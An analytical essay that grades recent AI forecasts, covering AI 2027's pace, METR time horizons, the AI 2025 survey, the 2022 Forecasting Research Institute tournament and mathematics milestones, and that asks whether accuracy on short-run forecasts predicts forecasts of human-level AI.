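In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is consistent with the August grading, which measures how far AI has come since April 2025 rather than how much AI was speeding up progress in November. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI had covered a little over 14 months of the scenario in 19 months, so it was almost five months behind.

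In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The team interpreted METR's assessment to mean that AI had made *overall* progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. That is a larger effect, because overall progress also depends on growth in computation. If software contributes half of progress, making software research 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software research would have to be 2.4 times as fast.

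The lead could easily disappear. At the low end of METR's range, AI's share of the acceleration is only 1.24-fold, which corresponds to software research going about 1.5 times as fast. That would put Anthropic behind the scenario. The estimate also covers one company's progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the grading includes revenue and valuations. AI's help with research was the measure furthest behind in February, so part of its rise probably reflects better evidence from inside Anthropic.

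### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about 5 hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case the recent trend was faster.

Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. The original forecast would then have required only one more doubling in ten months, slower than the average of one every seven months that METR had measured since 2019. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours, which implies a doubling about every 3.3 months. It may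 never be possible to check either forecast, because METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project derived a factor of 1.7 from METR's report. By that estimate, AI increased the pace of progress by 70%, between 2 and 5 times the 15% to 30% that Greenblatt expected. His private estimate of labour uplift, which Lifland and colleagues cited in August, was 1.7. Under Cotra's formula, that labour uplift speeds up total progress by a factor of about 1.15 to 1.25, so his forecast was consistent with what he believed about researchers' productivity. If the forecast was wrong, researchers were probably gaining more from AI than he thought, or running many more experiments.

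The AI Futures Model also underestimated the acceleration. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. About one in 25 events given a 4% chance should happen if a forecaster is well calibrated, so one surprise isn't conclusive. But the team may also have overcorrected. *AI 2027* had assumed too much help from AI in its early part, and the team then built a model in which AI sped up research more slowly.

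Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. How far these forecasts missed also depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. If the true overall speed-up was 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, Greenblatt's forecast was about right.

### A survey with mostly good benchmark forecasts

The AI 2025 survey avoids that problem, since most of its questions had published answers. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, collected predictions from 421 people for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results, from which the pace ratios follow:

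| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

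The ratios depend on the starting value and the scale. Some people answered before OpenAI announced o3, when the best known score on SWE-bench Verified was 55%. Starting from that score raises the benchmark's ratio from 0.6 to 0.8. Comparing growth on a logarithmic scale lowers the ratio for revenue from 2.3 to 1.5.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because two opposite errors nearly cancelled. Before o3, the median was about 30% too low. OpenAI then reported a jump from 2% to about 25%, and the median among later respondents was about 10% too high.

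The survey's worst forecast was for revenue. Its baseline was partly out of date, because the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. But even from the right baseline, threefold growth, the high end of what many respondents expected, would have brought revenue to only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the actual result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue.

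### The 2022 tournament

People with less interest in AI did much worse. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what AI went on to achieve:

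| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters made something closer to one large error than four separate ones, because all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly. Anyone who did not foresee that was likely to miss everything in the table. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives 1 in 32,000, which greatly exaggerates the failure.

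The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.6 million. So they did not expect all technologies to move slowly.

Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Grace and colleagues had worried in 2017 that expert forecasts might have this problem, citing research in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation. They hoped AI would be different because its progress had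 been fairly regular.

Forecasters can learn from such mistakes, some faster than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a series of benchmark forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters were still underestimating it.

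Forecasters were still underestimating progress in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved 3.

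### Milestones in mathematics

The largest errors concern mathematics. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), people expected AI to stay below 5% on FrontierMath for years after its launch in December 2024, but it reached 10% to 25% within months. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

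In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2045, and of solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2050. Todd reports that the median in a similar survey in December 2024 was about 2054, so researchers had, if anything, moved the date later. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement of its Navier–Stokes solution to 8 September 2026, about 24 years before 2050. The other proofs from that autumn easily meet the standard for a publishable theorem.

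A pace ratio can only be calculated for a quantity that rises gradually. A proof is either complete or not, so one that arrived after 3 years instead of the expected 27 does not show that AI is progressing nine times as fast as researchers expected.

Many of the survey's other forecasts can't be scored yet. For example, respondents gave a 50% chance that a machine would be able to install the wiring in a new house by 2040.

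### Which way the errors lean

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress on benchmarks and mathematics, and the growth of revenue. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that it passed $100 billion in July. Forecasts of public concern have been too high. The median forecast in the AI 2025 survey was that 2% of Americans would call technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Public attention was also the biggest error in *AI 2027*, according to the August grading of its predictions. Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far.

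Bold public predictions about AI have tended to be too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 well-known predictions, of which five had come due by August. The one about gold at the Mathematical Olympiad was right. The other four were wrong, including predictions that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the site picks the most publicized predictions, a similar list for any fast-moving field would probably include many failures. Todd is kinder to company leaders and thinks anyone who read their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done quite well.

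Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too slow. In early 2025, he wasn't sure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. If a model goes from 2% to 4% on a benchmark in one step, an equal step from 10% should take it to about 20%, not 12%.

The record also looks more one-sided than it is, because milestones reached early are counted before any can be late. Suppose researchers name ten milestones, give each an even chance of arriving within 20 years, and are perfectly calibrated. After three years, every milestone reached has arrived at least 17 years before its median date, and none can be late yet. The mathematical results are therefore weaker evidence of a general bias than they seem. Questions with fixed dates don't have this problem, because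 they can be scored on those dates whether or not the milestone has been reached. Most questions in the tournament and the AI 2025 survey had fixed dates, and the forecasts on AI capabilities still mostly underestimated progress.

### From short-run scores to human-level AI

So far, people who forecast the next year well don't agree about when human-level AI will arrive. If they did, we would have a good reason to trust their dates. Half of the AI 2025 respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were about as accurate as those of the respondents who gave later dates. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

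One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what the results mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away, largely because he puts less weight than Lifland does on high scores as evidence that AI can do real work.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. This is weak evidence about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because the long-run questions were about catastrophes and many of the short-run ones had nothing to do with AI. The results also don't show that forecasting skill is useless over long periods, because a few related questions aren't enough to distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

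Four years later, Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. This is real evidence of skill, but selection weakens it, because many people have written scenarios and readers remember the ones that came true. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard for an essay of the same name that predicted AGI by 2027, counts three major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade.

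Long-run forecasts can also look better or worse from month to month before anyone knows the outcome. In 2025, the *AI 2027* team's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland distrusted it and forecast 2030. In August 2026, he thought 2030 looked "more right". By November, he and his colleagues expected an automated AI researcher, a later milestone than the superhuman coder, in 2027.

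The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct answer nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it 99% and the experts 91%, which is almost no evidence about which group to trust on later dates.
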